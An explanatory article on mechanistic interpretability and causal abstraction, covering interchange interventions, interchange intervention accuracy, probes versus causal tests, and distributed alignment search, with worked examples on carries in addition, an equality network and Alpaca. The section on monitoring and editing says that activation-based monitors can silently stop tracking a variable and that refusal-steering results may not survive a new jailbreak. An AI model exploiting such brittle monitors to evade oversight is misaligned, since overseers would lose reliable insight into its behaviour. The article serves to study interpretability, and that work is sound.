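# Do the internal components of language models correspond to causal variables that hold across prompts?

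## What it would mean for a component to be a causal variable

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain what a neural network does by studying how it computes, whereas ordinary testing looks only at inputs and outputs. Much of the work concerns language models, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Findings often take the form "this part of the model represents X" or "this part computes X", where X may be the subject of a sentence, the country a city is in, or the carry in a sum. Researchers usually base these findings on a narrow set of prompts, many of them copies of one template with different words filled in. Other people then repeat the finding as a fact about the model without mentioning the prompts.

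Whether it is a fact about a model that one of its parts represents a variable X depends partly on what "represents" means. On a weak reading, it means that someone can work out the value of X from the part's activity. On a strict reading, which comes from causal modelling, X must be a causal variable of the network. This requires that some part holds the value of X, and that setting that part to another value changes the later computation in the way a change in X should, and changes nothing else. Many parts satisfy the weak reading but not the strict one.

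### From a prompt to an answer

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words, digits or punctuation marks. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) gives the standard account of how the model processes them. The model turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers), revises these vectors layer by layer, and then assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations. They change with every prompt, while the weights, which were set during training, stay the same.

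Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer layer makes two additions to the vector at each position. Leaving out some rescaling,

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

where $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer $\ell$, $a_\ell$ comes from the attention heads and $m_\ell$ from a block called the multi-layer perceptron (MLP). An attention head moves information between positions: it computes how much weight to give each position it can look at, and adds a mixture of what it finds there to the position it is working on. The MLP works on one position at a time. The running total $h$ is the residual stream. There is one stream per token, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) likens it to a memory in which heads read and write, each using only a small part of the space.

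Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the stream at any point equals the original token vector plus everything the heads and MLPs have added so far. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) credit this property with letting researchers break a computation into pieces and study what each one contributed. A "component" is any such piece that researchers can read or change: a neuron, a head, a layer's output, or a direction in the space of activations. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers look for features, directions or subspaces that might each carry one concept.

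### The carry in 27 + 64

Take a model that receives "The sum of 27 and 64 is" and answers 91. School arithmetic suggests how it might have got there. Write the two numbers as $x_{10}x_1$ and $y_{10}y_1$. Then

- the carry is 1 if $x_1 + y_1 > 9$, and 0 otherwise;
- the last digit of the answer is $(x_1 + y_1) \bmod 10$;
- the digits before it are $x_{10} + y_{10} + \text{carry}$.

Here 7 + 4 = 11, so the last digit is 1, the carry is 1, and the tens come to 2 + 6 + 1 = 9.

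The right answer does not show that the network does this. A network could instead estimate that the sum is between 88 and 97 and separately work out that it ends in 1. Only 91 fits both, so the network would still answer correctly, without any component having to represent a carry.

To tell the two apart, one has to change something inside the model. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses the sum 27 + 64. An experimenter first runs the model on 18 + 11, where 8 + 1 = 9 and nothing carries, and records the activation of the component that supposedly holds the carry. The experimenter then runs 27 + 64 again, replacing that component's activation with the recorded value. If the component holds the carry and the model uses it, the tens come to 2 + 6 + 0 = 8 and the model answers 81 instead of 91.

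An answer of 81 is informative because it is wrong for both sums. If the component had no effect on the output, the answer would stay at 91, and if it held the whole answer, the result would be 29, the sum of 18 and 11. A second check copies the component's value from a sum that does carry, such as 38 + 45. The answer should then stay at 91, and if it changes, the component holds something besides the carry.

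This operation is called an interchange intervention, or activation patching. Here, the base prompt is 27 + 64 and the source prompt is 18 + 11. Researchers repeat the intervention over many pairs of prompts and report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of pairs on which the network gives the answer that the small causal model predicts. When the network's answers match these predictions in general, the small model is a causal abstraction of the network.

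It is an open question whether real models contain a carry in this sense. Sutter and colleagues report that Llama-3.1 8B, Meta's open-weight model, gets over 99% of two-digit sums right. Yet *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), tested five methods for finding the carry, and the best reached an IIA of 65% at its best layer in Llama. The results for Google's Gemma-2 2B were at chance. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that these models may have no such variable, or may encode it in a way their methods cannot isolate.

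A second example, from language, is the indirect object task, one of the most studied in the field. Given "Mary and John went to the shop. John gave a drink to", a competent model continues with "Mary". Candidate variables include the name that occurs twice ("John") and the position where that name first appears (second). A source prompt about Anna and Tom, in which Anna gives the drink, can separate them. If the component holds a position, inserting its value from the source prompt marks the first name in the base prompt as the repeated one, and the model should switch from "Mary" to "John". If it holds the name "Anna", the model should not switch, because Anna does not appear in the base prompt.

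### The tools

A *probe* is a small classifier, often a logistic regression, that a researcher trains to predict some quantity from a component's activations, without changing them. *Ablation* removes a component's contribution, for instance by setting it to zero or to its average, to test whether the behaviour gets worse. A *steering vector* is a direction that a researcher adds to the activations to push the model towards a behaviour, such as refusing a request. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large learned set, in the hope that each direction represents one concept. A *circuit* is a subset of the components and connections that a researcher proposes as the cause of a behaviour. Song (2026), in *Understanding Language Models 1*, says that a feature corresponds to a causal variable and a circuit to the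 causal graph that links the variables, and that patching, ablation and steering are all interventions on those variables.

Of these, only the interchange intervention by itself tests whether a component holds the *value* of a particular variable. Ablating a component might ruin addition because the component holds the carry, because it holds the operands, or because the rest of the model malfunctions without its usual input.

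### Why reading a quantity is not enough

A thought experiment by Sutter and colleagues shows that a probe can read information from a component even if the model does not use it. They imagine adding a neuron to a language model whose activation is −1 when the subject of the sentence is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. A probe can read gender from this neuron perfectly, but the neuron has no outgoing weights, so it cannot affect the model's output on any input.

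Real networks contain a lot of information that follows from the input, whether or not the model needs it. The carry in 27 + 64, for example, depends only on the 7 and the 4, which are both in the prompt. If the activations retain those digits in a convenient form, a probe may find the carry by, in effect, adding them itself.

Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, reports a similar case in the open model Olmo-3-7B, using sums of two, four and six digits. At the end of the prompt, probes predicted the carry into a column with 71% accuracy in an early post-training checkpoint and 74% in the final one, modestly but clearly above the 57% from always guessing the more common value. Dalton then moved activations along the probe's direction to where they would lie if the carry had the opposite value. This changed the model's preference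 for the correspondingly changed answer no more than moving them along random directions did. Distributed alignment search, which learns which part of an activation to swap, did slightly better. On 64 held-out pairs, it produced the predicted answer in 1.6% of cases for the early checkpoint and 12.5% for the final one, whereas direct patching never produced it.

Dalton cautions that Olmo may still have a carry, since the computation may be spread over several tokens and layers, the encoding may be nonlinear, or the interventions may have targeted the wrong location. But his results do show that even if a probe can read the carry at some location, changing it there may not change the sum.

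A probe can also fail to find a variable in a component that affects the model's output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in *vision* transformers that count objects, patching the object tokens in middle layers flips predictions, even though probes recover little of the count from them. In the final layer, a probe can recover the count from the object tokens, but patching them no longer affects the prediction. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to break a language model's activations into features, and compares the features that a probe relies on with those to which the model's true-or-false answer is most sensitive. Many of the probe's features have little effect on the answer. It seems right to use a probe to generate a hypothesis about where a variable might be and then test the hypothesis by other means, such as intervention,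 as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) advises.

### What "the same variable" can mean

Suppose the carry test succeeds in some model on prompts of the form "The sum of 27 and 64 is". People who say the model uses the same variable for "27 + 64 =" may mean any of three things.

They may mean that the carry is in the same *location* across prompts, such as the same layer, head or position. But positions shift with the wording. Mueller and colleagues point out that in multiple-choice questions, the token of the correct option comes later as the question gets longer, so their benchmark allows the location to be a rule ("the token of the correct answer") instead of a fixed index. Tokenisation also matters. The number 64 is one token in Llama-3.1 and two in Gemma-2, so "the token of the second number" can refer to one vector in Llama-3.1 and two in Gemma-2.

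People who say that a model uses the same variable across prompts may mean that the *encoding* is the same. In addition problems, for example, the same direction in activation space would represent the carry, with the same values for 0 and 1. They may instead mean that the *causal role* is the same, so that switching off the carry lowers the tens digit by one, wherever the carry is located and however it is encoded.

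The attention heads with the largest causal effect on a model's answer can differ from those that encode a concept the same way across question formats. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) compares two summaries of a prompt, each made by adding up the activations of selected heads. "Function vectors" use the heads with the largest causal effect on the answer, and "concept vectors" use the heads whose activity best tracks the concept in question. In Llama-3.1 70B, the concept vectors group by concept across question formats, while the function vectors group by format. Within one type of format, the function vectors are nearly identical (a mean cosine similarity of 0.90, where 1 is the same direction).

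The choice of source and base prompts determines whether an experiment tests only for a shared role or also for compatible encodings. Using the format "27 + 64 =" for both prompts, and then separately using "The sum of 27 and 64 is" for both, tests whether a carry plays the same role in each format. If the source is in one format and the base is in the other, the later layers must also be able to use a value that the model produced under different wording. A variable could therefore pass both separate tests but fail the mixed one because its encodings in the two formats are incompatible.

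For comparisons between models, *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) similarly distinguishes what a component does, how it interacts with other components, and where it sits relative to the rest of the network. It treats having the same function as the minimum requirement.

### How far a finding reaches

"Invariant" is unfinished in another way. The philosopher James Woodward, whom *Against All Likelihood* (2026) quotes on the point, held that to call a relation invariant is to say something incomplete until one specifies the changes under which it holds. (He did not require it to hold exactly, which is fortunate for anyone working with an IIA below 100%.) For prompts, it helps to keep four ranges apart:

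| What changes | Addition | Indirect object |
|---|---|---|
| The words in one template | 38 + 45 for 27 + 64 | Anna and Tom for Mary and John |
| The wording or format | "27 + 64 =" for "The sum of 27 and 64 is" | "After Mary and John reached the shop, John handed a drink to" |
| The language or domain | The sum in French, or as two prices on a bill | The same story in Spanish |
| The task | Deciding whether 27 + 64 exceeds 90 | Answering "Who has the drink now?" |

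Passing the test in one row does not guarantee passing those above it. A carry variable might hold when the prompt is translated into French but fail when someone asks for the digits in reverse order. Most held-out tests stay near the top of the table. For example, the hidden test set for the indirect object task in *MIB* contains names and objects that are not in the public data, and its arithmetic data use six wordings for each pair of numbers. These checks are useful, but they provide little evidence about the last two rows.

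Formatting alone can change the behaviour that the variable is meant to explain. When Dalton put a vertical bar between the digits of each number, the final Olmo checkpoint's accuracy on addition fell from 85.9% to 56.3%. The two conditions used different sums, so some of the gap may be chance. Still, a model that adds this much less accurately in the new format may well be computing the answer differently.

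### What the limits mean for monitoring and editing

A finding that holds only on the prompts tested can be good science about those prompts, but it is a poor basis for a monitor, which has to work on prompts that nobody has examined. Suppose an engineer builds a monitor that reads the carry from a model's activations, to flag sums in which the model drops it. If the encoding changes when the numbers are presented in a table, the monitor still returns a 0 or a 1, with no sign that its output has stopped tracking the carry. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make the same point about refusal, where the stakes are higher. If changing some activations changes how often a model refuses harmful requests, that supports a claim about the conditions tested. It does not show that the effect will persist under a new jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round the refusal.

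Editing a model's weights is riskier, because the change applies to every prompt the model then receives, including those where the edited component does some other job. Even a correct account of a mechanism may not let researchers control the model's behavior. Barez and colleagues mention the "hydra effect", in which other components compensate for one that a researcher has disabled, and note that an intervention that steers a model in one setting may fail in another.

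For addition, *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) describes separate groups of neurons for different digit positions. Swapping the group for the units digit changes only the units digit of the answer. These experiments deliberately use sums without carries so that the digit positions don't interact, and the paper investigates carries separately. When a sum involves a carry, changing a units digit can also change the tens digit of the answer. For example, changing 27 + 64 to 27 + 62 lowers the answer from 91 to 89. An engineer relying on the carry-free results would not know whether editing the units neurons would also update the tens digit. According to Dalton, no earlier study of arithmetic in language models had found a representation that changes an output digit correctly, updates the carry to match, and leaves the rest of the sum intact.

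## When a simpler causal model describes a network

A representation that updated the carry without changing the rest of the sum would behave like a variable in a small causal model of addition. The theory of causal abstraction, which began outside neural network research, defines this behavior precisely. In *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) asked when a detailed causal model of a system agrees with a simpler one. For example, one can describe a gas by the motions of its molecules or by its temperature and pressure, and both descriptions should give the same prediction about how heating affects the pressure.

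Sometimes a simpler causal model cannot agree with the detailed one. Doctors once treated total cholesterol as a cause of heart disease, and experiments with diets gave contradictory results. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which raises the risk, and HDL, which lowers it, so two diets can raise the total equally but have opposite effects on the heart. In *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, Xia and Bareinboim (2025) define the abstract invariance condition, which total cholesterol violates. It lets two detailed values share one coarse value only if they have the same downstream effects. When the condition fails, they propose treating an intervention on the coarse variable as a random choice among the detailed interventions. For example, "buy a cheap insurance plan" might mean buying a plan with a 90% chance of paying a claim or one with a 10% chance, and the coarse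 model predicts a mixture of the two outcomes.

### Causal models and hard interventions

A causal model consists of variables, the values each can take, and a mechanism for each that computes its value from other variables. In the addition model, the carry's mechanism is the rule that computes the carry from the last digits. To run the model, one sets the inputs and computes the other variables in order.

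A hard intervention replaces a variable's mechanism with a constant. For example, if the carry in 27 + 64 is set to 0, it no longer depends on the 7 and the 4, but the last digit of the answer still does. Giving a model an input is also a hard intervention on its input variables.

A neural network is itself a causal model, with activations as variables and the weights as part of the mechanisms. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers already know, in one sense, every causal fact about the network. Researchers can also measure and set each activation exactly, which nobody can do with the weather or a brain, but they lack a description of the network simple enough for a person to follow.

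### The commuting condition

Call the network $\mathcal{L}$ (for low-level) and the small model $\mathcal{H}$ (for high-level). Comparing them takes two translations. The function $\tau$ turns a complete state of the network into a complete state of the small model, and $\omega$ turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on the small model. The two models agree if, for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers,

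$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

The condition requires two procedures to end in the same state for every covered intervention. One is to intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. The other is to translate the intervention, apply it to the simpler causal model and run that model.

Rubenstein and colleagues called this relation an exact transformation and defined it for probability distributions. The version above, from Geiger, Harding and Icard's *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), is suited to networks whose activations are fully determined by the input. The map $\omega$ must also meet two conditions. Every intervention on the small model needs at least one counterpart in the network, so that the small model does not describe manipulations that nobody can carry out. And if one network intervention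 extends another by fixing more variables, its translation must keep every value that the other's translation fixes.

Even so, $\tau$ can still compute each high-level variable from the whole state of the network. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) notes that Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern criticised exact transformations in *Abstracting Causal Models* (2019). *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability* (2024) describes their alternative as a series of progressively stricter definitions. The most relevant here is *constructive abstraction*, which gives each high-level variable its own group of low-level variables. The groups may not overlap, each high-level value depends only on its own group, and low-level variables outside every group are left out of the description. According to Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, the idea goes back at least to work by Simon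 and Ando in 1961, but Beckers and Halpern made it explicit and gave examples of exact transformations that are not constructive abstractions.

### A network that compares two comparisons

Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate constructive abstraction with a network small enough to check by hand. It receives four binary inputs, in two pairs, and has to decide whether the pairs agree: both made of equal numbers, or both made of unequal ones. (Psychologists use a version with shapes and faces to test abstract reasoning in infants and animals.) An obvious small model for the task is

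- $B_1 = 1$ if $A_1 = A_2$, and 0 otherwise;
- $B_2 = 1$ if $A_3 = A_4$, and 0 otherwise;
- $C = 1$ if $B_1 = B_2$, and 0 otherwise.

The network has two layers of four neurons and a single output. Each neuron applies a function called ReLU, which turns negative numbers into 0 and leaves the rest alone. The first layer computes

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1), \quad h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_3 - x_4), \quad h_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_4 - x_3)$$

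Write $p = h_1 + h_2$ and $q = h_3 + h_4$. On an ordinary run these are the gaps between the numbers in each pair. The second layer computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(p-q)$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(q-p)$, $p$ and $q$, and the output adds them up with weights 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99:

$$Y = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(|p - q| - 0.99(p + q)\big)$$

An output of 0 means that the pairs agree, and any output above 0 means that they disagree. The last two weights must be negative, and readers who look them up may want to check the signs. If those weights were +0.99, the input 1, 0, 1, 0 would give 1.98, which means "disagree", even though the pairs agree because both are unequal. *Causal Abstraction* includes the minus signs in its formula for a larger version of this network.

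The alignment assigns $h_1$ and $h_2$ to $B_1$, and $h_3$ and $h_4$ to $B_2$. $B_1$ is 1 when $h_1 = h_2$ and 0 otherwise, and $B_2$ does the same for $h_3$ and $h_4$. This simplifies the network by dropping variables (the second layer, which is assigned to neither), merging variables (the neurons in each pair) and merging values, since (1, 0) and (0, 1) both become "unequal". Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues show that these three operations are enough to build any alignment of this type. Merging (1, 0) and (0, 1) is harmless because both give $p = 1$ and have the same effect on the later layers, so they meet Xia and Bareinboim's condition.

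With 1, 1, 1, 0 as the base input and 1, 0, 0, 0 as the source, the next intervention moves the value of $B_1$ from source to base.

| | Network | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Base: 1, 1, 1, 0 | First layer 0, 0, 1, 0; $Y = 0.01$ (disagree) | $B_1 = 1$, $B_2 = 0$, $C = 0$ |
| Source: 1, 0, 0, 0 | First layer 1, 0, 0, 0; $Y = 0.01$ (disagree) | $B_1 = 0$, $B_2 = 1$, $C = 0$ |
| Base, with $B_1$ from the source | First layer 1, 0, 1, 0; $Y = 0$ (agree) | $B_1 = 0$, $B_2 = 0$, $C = 1$ |

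After the swap, both models return "agree". Like the 81 in the carry test, this is an answer that neither input gives by itself.

The 16 possible inputs make 256 pairs of base and source, but four cases cover them all, because after any such swap $p$ and $q$ are each 0 or 1, and $Y$ depends on nothing else. $Y$ is 0 if $p$ and $q$ are equal and 0.01 if they differ, as the small model predicts. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues ran the check in code for their larger network, which compares triangles, squares and pentagons. Its 81 inputs make 6,561 pairs of base and source for each of the two middle variables, and 531,441 combinations for setting both from separate sources.

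### Changing coordinates first

That hand-built network gives each variable its own neurons by design, but trained networks seldom separate variables so cleanly. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues give a minimal example of the usual problem. Their model computes whether two binary inputs are both 1, but it first rotates the inputs by 20 degrees and stores the result in two neurons. The input (1, 0) becomes roughly (0.94, −0.34), and (0, 1) becomes roughly (0.34, 0.94), so each neuron depends on both inputs.

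Suppose the base is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 0), and an experimenter wants to change only the first input's stored value, from 0 to 1. The model should then behave as if it had received (1, 1) and answer "yes". Copying the first neuron from the source gives (0.94, 0.94), which no input produces, and the model answers "no". If the experimenter instead undoes the rotation, copies the first coordinate from the source and reapplies the rotation, the neurons hold (1.28, 0.60), the activations for (1, 1), and the model answers "yes".

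Re-describing a model in this way is called a *translation*. A translation must be invertible, so that no information is lost, and it changes only which quantities count as variables, leaving the computation the same. A distributed interchange intervention swaps a value in the new coordinates and then converts back. When researchers trained a network on the equality task, they could not find separate groups of neurons for $B_1$ and $B_2$, but the small model fitted after they rotated one hidden layer. Distributed alignment search learns such a rotation.

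In Geiger, Harding and Icard's account of computation, a network implements an algorithm only if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of some translation of the network. They do not claim that this condition is sufficient, because a complicated enough translation can make an algorithm fit a network that does not seem to implement it.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

The commuting condition either holds or fails, and for a trained network it will usually fail somewhere. IIA gives partial credit. For $N$ pairs of a base $b_k$ and a source $s_k$,

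$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\,\mathrm{out}_{\mathcal{L}}(b_k, s_k) = \mathrm{out}_{\mathcal{H}}(b_k, s_k)\,\big]$$

Here $\mathrm{out}_{\mathcal{L}}$ and $\mathrm{out}_{\mathcal{H}}$ are the answers of the network and the small model after the swap, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if they are equal and 0 otherwise. IIA compares only final answers, whereas the commuting condition compares complete states. The general definition in *Causal Abstraction* replaces the plain average with an expectation over a probability distribution of interventions, which the researcher has to choose.

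A researcher studying the equality network might assign $B_1$ to the neuron $h_1$ alone. The table compares this assignment with the correct one on five pairs, giving each answer as a value of $C$.

| Base | Source | Small model | Network, swapping $h_1$ and $h_2$ | Network, swapping $h_1$ only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
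| 0, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correct assignment scores 5 out of 5, an IIA of 100%. The wrong one scores 3 out of 5, or 60%, and 69% over all 256 pairs.

An inert neuron, one with no effect on the output, would score 50% on the same pairs, so 69% does not mean that $h_1$ is mostly right. In half of the pairs, the base and the source have the same value of $B_1$, so the answer should not change. On these pairs, the inert neuron scores 100% and $h_1$ scores 87.5%. On the pairs where $B_1$ differs, the inert neuron scores 0% and $h_1$ scores 50%. An IIA is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the mix of pairs and the score that an irrelevant component would get on them.

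In this example the score falls short because $h_1$ holds only part of the variable. It detects when $x_1$ is larger than $x_2$, but not when $x_2$ is larger. Other faults could produce the same score. The component might hold $B_1$ together with something else, so that the swap changes too much, or the small model might describe the network on only some inputs. Poor performance on the task can also lower the score, because IIA is ordinary accuracy when the base and the source are the same input. Looking at which pairs fail is often more useful than the score. All the failures of $h_1$ occur when the first two inputs are 0, 1 in either the base or the source but not in both, which indicates that the swap leaves out the neuron that detects this case.

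Adding exceptions to the simpler model can always raise the score. Geiger, Harding and Icard imagine a network that follows the equality model except on one pair of unequal objects, which it treats as equal. A model that included this exception would fit perfectly, but it would also count the network's output for that pair as correct. We can call that output an error only if we prefer the simpler model despite its worse fit.

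An average can also hide how large the worst errors are. In an example from Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, the detailed model adds whole numbers and the coarse model adds only multiples of ten. For 27 + 64, the coarse model computes 20 + 60 = 80, while the true sum, 91, rounds down to 90. The gap is 10 when the last digits carry, which happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs, and 0 otherwise, so the average gap is 4.5. An earlier measure by Beckers, Frederick Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) instead takes the largest gap over all interventions, which here is 10. The largest gap seems more relevant for a safety monitor, though it is much harder to establish by sampling.

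### The prompts are part of the claim

Rubenstein and colleagues define a causal model together with a list of the interventions it covers. They describe a room with two light bulbs and a window. Someone who can remove the bulbs but cannot reach the switch or block the window can turn either bulb off, but cannot force one on or make the room dark. A model limited to those interventions does not predict what would happen if somebody drew curtains.

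The same applies to prompts, because choosing a prompt is an intervention on the inputs. The equality model describes its network perfectly on binary inputs but can fail on others. In the input 1, 0, 0.004, 0, both pairs are unequal, so the right answer is "agree". But $p$ is 1 and $q$ is 0.004, which makes $Y$ about 0.002, and the network answers "disagree". It makes this error whenever both gaps are above zero and one is more than 199 times the other. The 256 binary tests don't reveal the error because two nonzero gaps are always the same size on binary inputs.

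Testing only sums without a carry would mislead in the same way. On sums such as 23 + 45, a small causal model with no carry variable could match a competent language model under every intervention on the digits, but it would predict 81 instead of 91 for 27 + 64.

The range of interventions matters as much as the range of prompts. If a study never intervenes on the intermediate variables, every simpler causal model that gives the right answers passes, regardless of what its intermediate variables are. Each added intervention is another chance for the simpler model to be wrong, so an abstraction that holds under many interventions is a stronger claim about the network.

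Geiger, Harding and Icard raise this problem for interpretability, asking whether a variable might exist only on the narrow set of inputs that researchers used to find it. They expect the question to matter more as search tools become more powerful and so more able to overfit. They compare the problem to that of a child who passes the equality task with shapes and faces. If she then fails with arrows pointing up and down, although she can tell up from down, her earlier success did not come from a general idea of sameness, but at best from one that covers a limited domain.

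### Internal values that no input produces

An experimenter must also choose which activations to allow. It is possible to set $h_1$ and $h_2$ both to 1, although no input does this, because $x_1 - x_2$ and $x_2 - x_1$ cannot both be positive. The two neurons are equal, so the rule for reading $B_1$ gives 1, and for the input 1, 1, 1, 1 the small model still predicts "agree". In the network, however, $p$ is 2, $Y$ is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, and the answer is "disagree". As in the cholesterol problem, the rule gives (0, 0) and (1, 1) the same high-level value even though they have different effects.

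Reading $B_1$ as 1 only when both neurons are 0 fixes this case. But if someone sets $h_1$ to 200 while $h_2$ is 0 and the other pair has a gap of 1, the network outputs "disagree" when it should output "agree". If the small model has to hold for every value an experimenter could set, it does not describe this network, even though the designers built the network to fit that model.

Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues therefore restrict the interventions to values that real inputs produce. To interpret a component, they run the network on an input, record the component's activation, and map that activation to the value that the small model's variable takes on the same input. Activations that never occur are not interpreted. If two inputs produce the same activation but different values of the variable, the component cannot represent the variable and the proposed abstraction fails. For the equality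 network, the only interpreted values of ($h_1$, $h_2$) are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the small model fits exactly when interventions are restricted to these values. Interchange interventions satisfy the restriction automatically because they copy their values from actual runs.

The restriction seems reasonable if the aim is to explain what a network does with the inputs it receives, but it limits what one can conclude about other tools. Setting a neuron to zero, or adding a large steering vector, may put the network in a state that no prompt produces. An abstraction tested only with interchange interventions may not hold in that state.

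Even a value from a real run can end up in an unfamiliar combination of activations. This isn't a problem in the equality network, because the second layer receives input only from the first, and the patched activations 1, 0, 1, 0 are the ones that the input 1, 0, 1, 0 would produce. It can be a problem in a transformer. When an experimenter inserts "no carry" into 27 + 64, later layers may still have access to the 7 and the 4 through the residual stream, and no real sum has those last digits without a carry. If the model still answers 91, the component may never have held the carry, or later layers may have recomputed it from the digits.

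## How a variable is located in a model's activations

An interchange intervention tests a component that researchers have already chosen, and in a large network, choosing it is most of the work. Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, has 32 layers, each with a vector of 4,096 numbers per token, and a variable could lie along any direction in any of those vectors. Researchers used to try groups of neurons one at a time. In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), Geiger, Wu and colleagues replaced this approach with distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, to look for directions that make interchange interventions succeed.

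### The search, step by step

The researcher first chooses a high-level model, such as the carry algorithm for addition, and then looks for it in the network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this strategy "what-then-where". This strategy can find only variables that someone has proposed. If a network adds by combining a rough estimate with a last digit, a search for the carry may find nothing, and that result will not show that the network uses an estimate.

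The researcher then builds pairs of base and source prompts and runs the high-level model to get the answer it predicts after each swap. The pairs should be chosen so that different candidate variables predict different answers. Suppose the correct answer is D among options A, B, C and D in the base prompt, and X among options W, X, Y and Z in the source prompt. Swapping a component that holds the position of the correct option should make the model answer B, the second option in the base prompt, while swapping one that holds its letter should make the model answer X. If both prompts used the letters A to D, the two hypotheses would predict the same answer, and the researcher might mistake one variable for the other.

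Researchers next choose a layer and a token. They assume that the network has computed the variable by that point, stores it in the activation vector there, and has no second copy that later layers could use instead. They don't know in advance where this is true, so they usually repeat the search at many layers and a few likely tokens.

Call the chosen vector $r$, and say it has $d$ numbers. DAS looks for a matrix $Q$ with $k$ rows of $d$ numbers each. The rows are orthonormal: each has length 1, and they are at right angles to one another. Together they span a subspace that should hold the variable, and the patched vector is

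$$r_{\text{new}} = (I - Q^\top Q)\, r_{\text{base}} + Q^\top Q\, r_{\text{source}}$$

Multiplying by $Q^\top Q$ keeps the part of a vector that lies inside the subspace, and multiplying by $I - Q^\top Q$ keeps the rest. For example, the network that rotates its two inputs by 20 degrees has activations (0.34, 0.94) for the base (0, 1) and (0.94, −0.34) for the source (1, 0). If $Q$ has the single row (0.94, −0.34), the source activation lies entirely inside the subspace and the base activation lies entirely outside it. The patched vector is therefore the sum of the two activations, (1.28, 0.60), which is what the input (1, 1) would produce.

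The equation contains the method's strongest assumption, that the variable fills a flat subspace at right angles to everything the swap should leave unchanged. The search could miss a variable that the network encodes along a curve. If the size $k$ is too small, the subspace holds only part of the variable, as $h_1$ did in the equality network, and if $k$ is too large, the swap also transfers other information. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) chooses $k$ by training a separate matrix for each of several sizes and keeping the best.

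Training changes only $Q$, not the network's weights. For each pair, the patched network assigns a probability to every possible answer, and the loss is the cross-entropy, which is large when the predicted answer gets a low probability. Gradient descent adjusts $Q$ to reduce the loss over thousands of pairs. It can settle on a mediocre solution, so researchers often start from several random matrices and report the best result. Finally, they compute the IIA on pairs they kept out of training.

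### A perfect score for the wrong variable

Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on a small trained network that compares two comparisons, the equality task from the hand-built example. In a network with 16 neurons per layer, DAS found subspaces for the two equality variables in the first layer with an IIA of 100%, whereas no assignment to groups of neurons that they tried scored above 73%. The same search in the third layer scored 50%, which is chance. (These are scores on the training pairs.)

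Their other experiment used BERT, an older language model, which they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The two sentences differ in one word, such as "taxi" or "car" in "a man is talking to someone in a taxi". The proposed variable was whether the first word entails the second, and DAS again reached an IIA of 100%. But Geiger and colleagues then searched within the subspace they had found and could split it into one part for each word, with an IIA of up to 98%. BERT stored the two words there, and the subspace captured the entailment relation only because the words determine it.

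The first test could not have exposed this because the answer in this task depends only on the relation between the two words, so swapping both words has the same effect as swapping the relation. For the equality network, the corresponding second search scored 51%, so that network does seem to store "these two are equal" without storing which objects they were.

### Price ranges in Alpaca

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, took the method to Alpaca, a version of Meta's LLaMA tuned to follow instructions. The prompt told Alpaca to say yes only if an item cost between two amounts, such as $1.30 and $8.55, and then gave a price. Alpaca was right 85% of the time. Wu and colleagues wrote down four high-level models, each of which solves the task perfectly, and searched for the variables of each. (Their variant, Boundless DAS, learns the size of the subspace along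 with its direction.)

| Variables in the high-level model | Highest IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Is the price above the lower limit? | 90% | about 50% |
| Is it above the lower limit? Is it below the upper limit? | 86% | about 50% |
| The midpoint of the range | 70% | about 60% |
| The range itself, as one variable | 72% | about 60% |

In one example, the base prompt has a price of $1.50 and a range of $2.50 to $7.50, and the source prompt has a price of $9.50 and a range of $3.50 to $8.50. Neither price is within its range, so the right answer to both prompts is no. If the swap carries over only the source prompt's value for "above the lower limit", the answer to the base prompt should become yes.

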